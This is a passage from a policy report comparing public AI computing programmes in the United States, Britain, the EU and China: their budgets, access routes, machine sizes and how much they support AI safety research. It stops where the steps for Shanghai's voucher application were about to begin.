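The NAIRR Pilot's first call for projects, in early 2024, gave priority to "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", including ways to test AI systems, interpret what models learn, defend them against attack and make sure they obey safety guarantees. The pilot would consider medicine, the environment and other subjects "secondarily". This priority applied only to choosing projects, and NAIRR did not earmark any computing time for safety.

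The preference lasted only a few months. The call that opened in May 2024, reproduced in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, had 13 focus areas, one of which combined AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. The Biden administration was still in office, so President Trump's return in January 2025 cannot have caused the change.

By September 2025 NAIRR had reduced the list to six areas, none of which used the word "safety". The area closest to safety combined AI methods for scientific discovery with work to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust", so a project with no safety content can now fit it as well as one on interpretability. NAIRR still supports some safety-relevant work, including the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers study the internals of large language models.

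Cuts to research grants may have had more effect than the wording of the calls. NSF began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, some of them on detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NAIRR's first 35 projects included work on deepfake detection. NAIRR pays no salaries, so a team that loses its grant may be unable to use an allocation even if it can still get one.

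In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI, so anyone searching for these programmes now also needs to know that name. The term covers AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. NSF, for example, writes on its *Super Intelligence* page that it has funded "super intelligence research since the early 1960s".

### The Genesis Mission and the energy laboratories

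President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order instructs the Department of Energy to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform and use it to speed up research in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology. As a mission agency, the department funds research to meet its own goals, so unlike NSF it has direct uses for many of the results.

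The laboratories' new machines will be much larger than anything NAIRR has offered to most of its users. In October 2025 the department announced plans with Nvidia and Oracle for Solstice, a computer with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. It also announced new AI machines with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. R&D World reports that the White House has requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the two laboratories in fiscal 2027. That is 40 times what NAIRR received in 2026. The same budget would cut the department's Office of Science, which runs both laboratories, by 13.5%, according to the Association of American Universities.

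The Genesis Mission's main purpose is to use AI for science. Its computers could run very large safety experiments, but safety researchers would have to compete for computer time with researchers in the fields the mission was set up to help. NSF is also directing some of its AI money towards the mission. Its 2027 request says that new investments in its national AI institutes will target AI for science and the overlap between AI and quantum technology.

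### Regional hubs and state programmes

In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs, in which universities, local governments, companies and charities will share computing resources. NSF expects to make about ten awards of $4–12 million each over five years, according to Granted. The money pays for coordination and training, while the members supply the computers. The programme may therefore help regions most if they already have some hardware or a rich partner.

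New York and California also have programmes. Empire AI, which New York launched in 2024 with universities and private donors, runs shared computers at the University at Buffalo for researchers at its member institutions. California is at an earlier stage. A 2025 state law, SB 53, provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

| Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
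| NAIRR as the task force planned it | $2.6 billion over six years | Proposed in 2023 |
| NAIRR | $30 million for one year | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 |
| NAIRR Operations Center | $35 million over five years | Awarded in 2026 |
| State and regional hubs | $100 million, with awards lasting five years | Announced in 2026 |
| NSF's new supercomputing facility in Texas | $81 million for one year | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
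| AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge | $1.2 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |

### How to judge NAIRR

NAIRR's most prominent statistic is its reach, which Bruch puts at about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF's call for proposals suggested that the operations centre also track students, regions, patents, start-ups and conference papers. None of these examples measures progress on interpretability, security and trust, though that is one of NAIRR's four official goals.

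It is better to start with how much of the demand NAIRR meets. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (Antypas, 2024) reports that the first open call drew more than 150 requests. *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (Department of Energy, 2024) implies that fewer than a quarter succeeded at first, though some of the others may have received time later. Even an up-to-date success rate would overstate how much demand NAIRR meets, because the matching committee can approve a project but cut its hours. It would be more useful to compare the GPU-hours that teams requested, received and used, with safety projects counted separately.

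The size of a typical award determines which experiments are possible. If NAIRR had every H100 on its 2025 list of federal machines to itself all year, and divided the time equally among the roughly 360 teams and educators who join annually, each would get about 33,000 GPU-hours. That is a little over half of what the pathogen-filtering experiment needs. Actual shares of these machines must be smaller, since other scientists use them too. NAIRR can still support large experiments by giving a few teams much more than the rest. Granted reports that selected teams can now use thousands of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at NSF's facility in Texas. The median and largest awards would therefore be a better guide than the average to which experiments NAIRR can support.

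It also matters how many projects rely on donated resources, and whether public machines could run those projects if a donor withdrew. Most projects could move after a delay and some rewriting of code. A team testing a company's closed model could not, so NAIRR would need the company to guarantee access until the tests were finished, even if early results were embarrassing.

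## The United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource and the AI Security Institute

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the British counterpart of NAIRR. Researchers, small firms and public bodies can apply for free time on its supercomputers. The government paid for the machines, so AIRR has little need for donated cloud credits. The government has also promised some of this capacity to the AI Security Institute.

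### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

The AI Research Resource opened in July 2025 with two supercomputers. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation and cost £225 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Dawn, in Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips. A year before the launch, early users had access to about 400 of them, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Narayan, 2026).

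Isambard-AI alone has more than three times the computing power of the H100s and A100s on NAIRR's 2025 list of federally supported machines. Running all year, it would supply about 48 million GPU-hours, enough for almost seven training runs at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, or about two-thirds of one run of 10^26. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a world ranking of supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th.

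In January 2026 the government announced £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold with AMD chips, which it expected by spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*). The resulting machine, Zenith, entered early service in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*. AIRR now uses chips from three manufacturers. This protects it from the kind of supplier failure that closed the Princeton supercomputer centre, but teams may have to adapt code they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

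### The twentyfold expansion

In DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government committed more than £1 billion to making AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. The government abolished DSIT, its science and technology department, in July 2026, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now oversees AIRR.

The target is an increase from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". Dividing 21 AI exaFLOPS among Isambard-AI's chips would give each one almost four times the H100's peak speed in the number format common in training, so the government is evidently counting calculations with less precise numbers, which chips perform faster. If it uses the same format for the target, 420 AI exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 110,000 H100s, roughly a fifteenth of the computing power Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If it reaches 420 by counting even less precise calculations on newer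 chips, researchers will get less than a twentyfold gain.

DSIT scheduled most of the money for AI computing late in the roadmap, with about £250 million in the first phase and about £750 million from 2027. Annual spending is due to pass £300 million in 2029. Waiting allows the government to buy newer chips, but Isambard-AI has to handle most of the work until then. In April 2026, Narayan reported that both original machines still had the same number of chips as at launch. Zenith brings AIRR only a little closer to the target. Even if each of Dawn's chips matched one of Isambard-AI's, a sixfold increase at Cambridge would raise AIRR's total capacity by only about 80%.

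### The Edinburgh supercomputer

The government has separately committed up to £750 million to a national supercomputer in Edinburgh to replace ARCHER2. In summer 2024, according to Universities Scotland, the new Labour government announced that it might not fund a successor. Labour and its Conservative predecessor then argued over whether anyone had set the money aside. The Chancellor revived the project in June 2025.

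Construction began a year later. EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, gives autumn 2027 as the site's completion date in *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), but under the roadmap the computer was due to be running early that year. EPCC expects the computer to be about fifty times as powerful as ARCHER2.

The new machine will handle both AI and the simulations that ARCHER2 runs, so it should avoid its predecessor's main weakness for AI researchers. But it is meant for all of British science, including work on aircraft engines and floods, so only part of its £750 million budget should count as British spending on AI research. That budget is separate from the £1 billion for AIRR.

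### Who can get time on AIRR

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, runs AIRR's general access routes. The Sovereign AI Unit, which the government set up to strengthen the domestic AI industry, has its own routes.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours per project | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, firms and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 over 3 months | First-time users and tests of code |
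| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 over 3 months | AI products before their launch |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Researchers in universities, firms and other UK organisations | 50,000–150,000 over 6 months | New algorithms, early products and the government's five "missions", such as economic growth and clean energy |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers in UK organisations | 50,000–1.4 million over 6 or 12 months | AI for science |
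| Sovereign AI call (closed July 2025) | Groups in universities and public research bodies | No figure in the call | Fundamental AI research, biosciences, materials, and defence and national security |
| Sovereign AI fund | Start-ups | Up to 1 million | British AI companies with prospects of rapid growth |

UKRI wants teams to prove themselves on small awards first. In its call for the Innovator route, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, UKRI expected applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. Teams without this experience got only part of their time at first, then had a month to show that their work could run at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. This is a reasonable check on whether the code works, but it gives teams no reason to use compute sparingly.

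The size limits leave a gap between Gateway and the open call. An academic who needs 30,000 GPU-hours needs three times the Gateway limit but less than the open call's minimum. The pathogen-filtering experiment, at about 61,000 GPU-hours, would have just met that minimum. The team could have trained the first of its ten models on a Gateway award.

The open call of June 2026 offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of the machine's annual capacity. That was enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. UKRI had earlier offered the same total in a call for AI in science, with awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours.

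The Sovereign AI Unit works faster and selects more narrowly. Its first call for researchers, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), opened on 30 June and closed on 7 July. A panel of independent AI researchers judged applicants' answers to 17 questions. Applicants had to show that a shortage of compute, rather than expertise, was holding their organisation back. The one-week deadline suits groups that have already designed an experiment and need only compute to run it.

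The unit's £500 million fund operates like a venture capital firm. It made its first investment in Callosum, which builds software infrastructure for AI, and gave computing time to six other start-ups. They include Cosine, which makes a coding assistant; Prima Mente, which uses AI to study biology; and Doubleword, which aims to make AI cheaper to run. Judging by the University of Bristol's descriptions, none of the seven has AI safety as its main business. If all six received the maximum, they would have 6 million GPU-hours in total, three-quarters of what UKRI offered the whole country in the open call.

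### Choosing partly by lot

UKRI selects projects for its larger awards through a combination of peer review and chance. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, its own page for the 2026 open call, sets out the procedure:

1. UKRI checks that each application is eligible and within the call's remit.
2. The applicants review one another. Each receives up to five proposals, and UKRI rejects the application of anyone who fails to return the reviews on time. It separates the reviewers into pools so that nobody can improve their own ranking by marking down a rival.
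3. UKRI sorts the applications into three tiers according to the reviews.
4. Projects in the top tier have first claim on the computing time. If there isn't enough for all of them, UKRI uses "partial randomisation" to choose.
5. UKRI can then choose projects from the middle tier, again partly at random, until the budget runs out.

Suppose one pool has 2 million GPU-hours and its top-tier projects need 1.2 million. If eight middle-tier projects have each asked for 200,000, there is room for four of them, and a random draw can help decide which. Bottom-tier projects can't enter the draw because they fall below its quality threshold. UKRI and the department make the final decision.

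A draw spares reviewers from making fine distinctions between proposals of similar quality, and it could later help researchers measure what the awards achieved. The criteria still influence the outcome, since the reviews determine who gets into the draw.

Two of those criteria come close to a test of additionality. The first requires applicants to show that their progress depends on getting more compute. Under the second, they can score for an opportunity that "would not be possible without access to the AIRR", but they can also score for ambition or novelty instead. A well-funded team with an exciting idea could therefore score well on the second even if it could buy the chips elsewhere.

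The draw matters only when good applications exceed the budget, and at first they apparently didn't. Salmon reports that the consultancy London Economics evaluated AIRR's early operation for the government and found there was enough capacity to meet demand. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The consultants also saw signs that demand was approaching capacity, particularly as the Sovereign AI Unit gave computing time to start-ups.

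About two-fifths of surveyed users told the evaluators that AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services. The survey covered people who received free computing time, so it can't show whether these would have come about without AIRR. A companion report estimates that the UK's public spending on AI compute returns six pounds for every pound, but neither that estimate nor the survey figure measures safety.

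Estimates of national demand are even less reliable. Technopolis, another consultancy, puts current British demand at 33–40 billion H100-hours a year and estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the demand for advanced compute. If both figures referred to GPU-hours, the programmes would need more than 500,000 H100s running all year to supply that share, about a hundred times the number of GPUs in Isambard-AI. The 15% probably reflects how survey respondents described their use, so it is a poor basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

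### Safety in the calls for projects

AI safety research is not a listed priority for any of these routes. The *AI open access call* has six priority areas. Five are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The sixth, "AI for scientific discovery", covers new algorithms and software tools, so a team with a new interpretability method might fit there if it presented the method as a tool for scientists. Applicants must also address ethics and responsible research, but this criterion concerns how they conduct their own project.

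The Sovereign AI call offered more scope for safety research. "Fundamental AI research" could include work on alignment, although the call particularly emphasised embodied AI (systems, such as robots, that act in the physical world). "AI for defence and national security" could include defences against attacks on models.

Safety was more prominent when the government was planning AIRR. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge, Intel and Dell join forces on UK’s fastest AI supercomputer*, which announced Dawn's first phase, described AIRR's purpose as supporting "critical work into the potential and safe use of the technology" and helping researchers make the most of AI. As in the United States, safety researchers can still apply, but only under headings written for other work. Their reviewers may also come from other fields, because applicants review one another and most of the open call's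 priorities are in the natural sciences.

### The AI Security Institute's remit

Britain's main provision for safety is the AI Security Institute, which is separate from these competitions. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, but not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

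Kyle maintained that the institute's work would not change, but critics thought its remit had narrowed. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the remit had previously included wider effects on society, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied in effect that other parts of his department were dealing with bias. That department no longer exists, so anyone relying on his assurance would need to find out which ministry took over the work.

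The institute's remit still has room for alignment and oversight, both in its own research and in the grants it gives to others, although its new name might suggest that it deals only with criminals and hostile states. In his letter, Kyle cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and says the country must not ignore them. Clark (2025), another minister, adds in an answer to Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, that the institute develops ways to reduce risks as well as studying them.

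### How much compute the institute gets

The 2025 roadmap guarantees both the institute and the Sovereign AI Unit "dedicated compute access" within AIRR. Each body decides how to use its share, outside UKRI's competitions. DSIT expected them to use the capacity for evaluating models, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and analysing the risks of the most advanced AI.

Reserved chips, like NAIRR's public machines, let the institute test open-weight models privately, but not closed ones. The institute also needs its own chips for any experiment that involves training models.

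The government has not said publicly how large the guarantee is. Neither the roadmap nor the ministerial statement on it published by UK Parliament gives a number of chips or GPU-hours, or a share of the machine. The amount makes a large difference to what the institute can do. One per cent of Isambard-AI would supply about 480,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for seven or eight experiments the size of the pathogen-filtering study, and ten per cent would be enough for nearly eighty.

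The institute might also get more compute in an emergency. UKRI and the department reserve the right to pause other users' access for high-priority projects and "urgent national requirements", which could include testing a dangerous new model. For routine work, judging the guarantee would require comparing the hours reserved for the institute with the hours it used. The government could publish both totals each year without revealing which models the institute tested.

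## The European Union: AI factories and gigafactories

The British government pays the full cost of AIRR, while the European Union shares the cost of its public compute with national governments through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg. EuroHPC began with supercomputers for scientific simulation. It now also oversees a network of "AI factories", and it is looking for companies to build much larger "gigafactories" and sell it computing time.

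### Who pays for EuroHPC

The European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members govern EuroHPC, which dates from 2018. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) lists three EU programmes that contribute to EuroHPC's budget: Digital Europe (€2.1 billion), the research programme Horizon Europe (€1.7 billion) and the Connecting Europe Facility (€300 million). National governments match these contributions.

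The slide deck *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts total investment in supercomputing and AI factories at about €10 billion for 2021–2027. That total includes supercomputers meant mainly for other sciences, and EuroHPC attributes only €2.6 billion to the AI factories and their partner sites. *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, nevertheless treats the whole €10 billion as investment in AI factories.

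### From scientific computing to AI factories

The EU has widened EuroHPC's purpose twice. In June 2024 the EU's member governments added AI factories, each of which combines an AI supercomputer with a data centre and support services. The EU can pay up to half the cost of buying and running the supercomputer, according to the Council of the EU's *EU plans to boost AI with supercomputers*. In January 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/150 added gigafactories and a separate programme for quantum computing.

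There are now 19 AI factories in 16 countries, along with 13 "antennas", smaller centres that connect users to a factory elsewhere. Most of the factories grew out of existing supercomputer sites. EuroHPC plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which it expects to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

Some of this capacity has yet to arrive. In July 2026, EuroHPC counted Alice Recoque, a French supercomputer, as already deployed, but EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (November 2026) gives 2027 as its expected arrival date.

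The most powerful AI factory is built around JUPITER, a German supercomputer with the computing power of about 24,000 H100s, more than four times that of Isambard-AI. Running all year, it would supply about 210 million GPU-hours. It also runs scientific simulations, so AI researchers get only part of that time.

### How to get computing time

EuroHPC gives its computing time away free. Companies have three routes of their own, and researchers have others.

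| Route | Who can apply | Time for review | What applicants can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies | 2 working days | Access to one section of a machine |
| Fast lane | Companies | 4 working days | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours over at most 3 months |
| Large scale | Companies | 10 working days | More than 50,000 GPU-hours over 3, 6 or 12 months |
| AI for science and collaborative EU projects | Universities, research institutes, public authorities and companies | 1 month | A fixed amount over 12 months |
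| Extreme scale | Researchers, companies and public bodies | 6 months | A very large amount over 12 months |

Companies can apply for playground or fast lane access at any time. EuroHPC reviews applications for large-scale access twice a month. The fast lane's limit is two and a half times that of Britain's Rapid Access route, and a company that needs more can apply directly for large-scale access. The EU therefore avoids the gap between small and large awards that British applicants face.

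EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* restrict these three routes to applicants from industry and refer university researchers to the AI for science route. Reviewers on that route assess proposals within a month, and EuroHPC allocates time first come, first served, so a strong proposal could lose out to a weaker one that arrived earlier.

If a university and a start-up both applied for the roughly 61,000 GPU-hours that the pathogen-filtering experiment needs, the start-up could have an answer two weeks after the next cut-off date, while the university would wait at least twice as long. A safety group set up as a company could use the faster routes, but it would have to present its experiment as industrial innovation.

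Extreme-scale access is for high-impact scientific projects that need exceptionally large amounts of computing. It has only two cut-off dates a year, so a team that just misses one could wait almost a year for a decision. That may be acceptable for a climate simulation, but it is too slow for a team that wants to test a new AI model while people are still using it.

### What size of model the factories suit

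Interface studied the first 13 AI factories and concluded that they suit research on medium-sized models but cannot support commercial AI across Europe at scale. As examples of what such machines can do, it cites models with about 30 billion and 70 billion parameters. Researchers trained the larger one on Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia chips that is not part of the AI factory network. Companies train models with hundreds of billions of parameters on much larger clusters, such as xAI's Colossus, which then had 200,000 chips.

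The size of the machines explains only part of this limit. If one team had JUPITER to itself, it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. According to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the models the company released in 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations. But no team gets JUPITER to itself for four months, and a company also needs a lot of compute for experiments before the final run.

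Interface also criticizes how the factories serve business. Universities and research institutes dominate the groups that run them, and only about half of the 13 had a private-sector or business-support partner. Nine cover at least five industries each, often with little connection to what local firms do. Allocations last at most a year, after which a growing company has to apply again or move to a commercial cloud. Interface expects firms to use the factories mainly to test ideas and adapt existing models.

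The AI factories are too small for what the European Commission wants. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, called a European AI "essential for our future independence" in a 2025 speech quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). She said that gigafactories would help start-ups develop and train their next generation of models.

The machines are large enough for a lot of safety research. The pathogen-filtering experiment would take the equivalent of two and a half hours on all of JUPITER. For a university safety team, waiting for access and competing for time are bigger obstacles than the size of the machine.

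### How the gigafactories would work

EuroHPC will not own the gigafactories. Groups of companies and investors will build them, and the EU and national governments will buy some of the computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) divides the projects into two sizes:

| | Medium (Lot 1) | Large (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
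| Minimum size at first, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the first phase, per project | €100 million | €200 million |
| Possible EU money for expansion, per project | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU can fund up to 17% of a project's spending on computing equipment. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, so together they would cover about a third. A large gigafactory would have to spend almost €5.9 billion on equipment to qualify for the full €1 billion of EU money. EuroHPC roughly estimates that a whole site would cost at least €4–5 billion.

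Only the first phase has secure funding. The EU could spend up to €5 billion on the seven projects, but €4 billion of this depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. National money could bring the total to €10 billion, and the Commission expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

The public buyers will pay in instalments over five years, starting when a site is ready to operate, so taxpayers don't pay for a gigafactory that never opens. The companies have to raise the construction money first, though a government contract should make it easier to borrow. Open Future describes the arrangement as using public money to guarantee demand.

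Public buyers will get only a small share of the machines' capacity. In the first phase, the EU and national governments would spend at least €2 billion if all seven projects went ahead with full funding. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would buy a billion GPU-hours over five years, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s running constantly. This is slightly less than JUPITER's capacity and about a tenth of the 220,000 H100-equivalents that the seven sites together must have. Most of the rest would go to commercial customers, which can include large foreign cloud companies.

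Even after expansion, the minimum for all seven sites is 600,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

### What has happened to the call

The gigafactories are running late. In October 2025, Interface reported that the EU planned to choose five by the end of that year from 76 expressions of interest. EuroHPC did not open the competition until 30 July 2026. Its announcement, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), set a deadline of 12 November for applications for up to seven sites. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and give them 18 months to start operating.

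By late October EuroHPC had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), and the deadline moved to 3 December. The lack of bids was weak evidence that companies weren't interested, since they often submit large tenders in the last few days. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-sized projects again, to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not yet finished the budget procedures needed to commit their share. Sharing costs with national governments lets the EU support more projects with the same money, but each project has to wait for both EU and national budgets.

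The deadline for the large projects has also been extended again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time to prepare, according to a news agency report based on unnamed sources in El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. EuroHPC's June plans allowed about seven weeks for evaluation, so it could decide on the large projects in mid-February and on the medium-sized ones in late March. If the winners signed contracts soon afterwards and used all 18 months, the first sites would open in the second half of 2028.

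*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Telia and three other firms plan to bid together for a gigafactory linking sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. In Spain, the national and Catalan governments have formed a consortium with Santander, Telefónica and other companies to bid for a large gigafactory. Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy and Portugal as the other countries backing large gigafactories.

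### Where safety comes in

EuroHPC has no access route for safety research, and its budget rules for the gigafactories reserve none of the public computing time for safety research. Its priority sectors for the AI factories include health, manufacturing, climate, space, finance and cybersecurity, which is the closest of the priority sectors to AI safety.

In the gigafactory competition, safety has at most a small effect on which bids win. The first stage of scoring gives 40% of the marks for technical quality, 40% for financial feasibility and 20% for potential impact. Within technical quality, 15 points out of 100 are for service, "including security/cybersecurity and trustworthiness", which makes service worth 6% of the marks for the stage. Bidders earn these points by supporting users well, protecting data, screening customers and complying with EU law. They don't have to support research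 into how AI models behave. The impact criteria cover competitiveness, talent and Europe's technological independence.

Gigafactories may also sell safety services, including "guardrails", which control what a model will accept or produce, and tools for checking compliance with the AI Act. These services could help a hospital or ministry use an existing model more safely, but they would do little to show whether the model had learned to deceive its users.

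The strongest safety requirements come from the AI Act. A company using all 25,000 chips of a new medium-sized gigafactory could pass the Act's 10^25 threshold in less than 12 days. It would then normally have to evaluate its model for systemic risks and reduce them. But the same duties would apply if it trained the model in a private data centre and sold it in the EU, so the law does not make public compute any more useful for safety. The law also does not give outside researchers any computing time.

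The EU and national governments could still set aside computing time for safety research after choosing the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU told potential bidders in June that the public buyers would decide who uses the time they buy, and each government will manage its own share. If they reserved 1% of the time in the example above, safety researchers would get about 2 million GPU-hours a year, enough for more than 30 experiments the size of the pathogen-filtering study.

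They would also need to reserve the right kind of access. EuroHPC plans to use 40–50% of its initial computing time for ready-made services, such as models that a gigafactory already hosts. Researchers could use these to test how a model responds to dangerous requests. They would need the rest, which provides direct access to chips and development tools, to train new models or examine a model's internals. The public buyers can shift the initial split by up to 10% in the first contract and change it more freely in later ones.

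## China: state computing networks and local vouchers

China has no single counterpart to NAIRR, AIRR or EuroHPC. The central government plans where large data centres should go and is connecting them into national networks, while cities and provinces pay part of local firms' computing costs. Telecoms companies, cloud providers and local state-owned firms run much of the hardware, so it is hard to tell how much counts as public compute.

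The industry ministry put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaFLOPS in June 2026, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). That equals the peak speed of about 2.2 million H100s, roughly 30% more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. The total includes commercial data centres, and the reported breakdown is by region rather than by owner.

### The national networks

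The East Data, West Computing building programme dates from 2022, according to Developing Telecoms. Most demand for computing comes from eastern China, where running data centres is expensive, while the west has cheap wind and solar power. According to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*, western centres take work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backups, while eastern centres keep the time-sensitive services.

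The programme has eight hub regions, some of them in the east. Qingyang, a western hub in Gansu province, had no large data centres in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaFLOPS, according to *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), from the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily. That is equivalent to roughly 110,000 H100s, or what Britain wants AIRR to have by 2030. Unlike AIRR, Qingyang's data centres are not a free service for researchers.

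The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) calls for a "national integrated computing power network" to connect such sites. The network sends a user's data and task to a data centre with suitable free chips. In April 2026 the government listed it among six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports more than 70 data links between hubs and major regions.

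Officials can so far monitor more of this capacity than they can direct. Pengcheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, runs a test platform that monitors about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity. But a China Mobile manager told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network needs a single authority to assign work and how data centres would share the income.

The national supercomputing network, a separate system overseen by the science ministry, looks more like the American and European programmes. University researchers, institutes and small companies can use it. In April 2026 its main site, in Zhengzhou, opened a cluster of 60,000 domestic AI chips for scientific research. China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) puts the whole network at more than 200,000 GPUs.

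The Zhengzhou cluster could supply about 526 million chip-hours a year, two and a half times as many as JUPITER. Its builder, Sugon, says its performance is on par with the world's best, but a chip count can't be converted into H100-equivalents without the speed of each chip. The totals also don't show how much time universities get.

### How vouchers work

Central planners first encouraged compute vouchers in December 2023, in guidance for the East Data, West Computing building programme. *From Vouchers to Visas*, by the American think tank Foreign Policy Research Institute, explains that the programme increases the supply of compute and vouchers help firms pay to use it. It puts a typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, enough for a small specialised model but far too little for a frontier one.

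Cities pay the subsidy in different ways. Shanghai's Qingpu district reimburses firms. Those that rented AI chips in September 2026 had until 23 October to claim, according to 绿色青浦's *来不及解释了，快上车* (2026), a post on the district's official account. Beijing gives firms electronic vouchers in advance. Firms have up to a year to spend them, and the supplier then claims the money from the city, according to 北京青年报's *北京首次发放“算力创新券”* (2026), a local newspaper report.

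Firms in Hangzhou's Binjiang district don't have to apply for the subsidy. The district worked with Alibaba Cloud to pay it as credit in each firm's cloud account (孟, 肖 and 涂, *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵*, 2026). The table also includes Beijing's economic development zone (北京经济技术开发区, *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南*) and Shanghai's city-wide scheme (上海市经济信息化委, *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施*, 2025).

| Issuer | Share of the bill | Yearly limit per user | Who can apply |
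|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Up to 30%; up to 100% for one year for young, small firms, with district money | No general limit stated | Organisations that rent AI computing |
| Qingpu district, Shanghai | Up to 30% | 15 million yuan | Organisations that rent AI computing for research and development |
| Beijing | Up to 25% of a contract | 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 for firms in recognised incubators | Small technology firms and start-up teams |
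| Beijing's development zone | Up to 30% | 20 million yuan | Firms, public institutions and social organisations in the zone |
| Binjiang district, Hangzhou | 60% | None reported | AI start-ups, including one-person companies |

Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* gives Shanghai's subsidy rate as up to 80%, but that figure does not appear in the city's own measures. The advertised limits can also be misleading. Beijing's development zone budgets 100 million yuan a year for its vouchers, which five firms receiving the maximum would use up.

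### A worked example from Shanghai

Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $84 million) for compute vouchers in 2025. If the vouchers covered 30% of every user's costs, they would support 2 billion yuan of rented computing. GMT8 Press' *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) puts the annual figure at 1 billion yuan, but that matches the 2025 total for compute, model-access and training-data vouchers combined.

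The city published its latest terms in 上海市经济信息化委's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). A firm that applies on its own goes through these steps:

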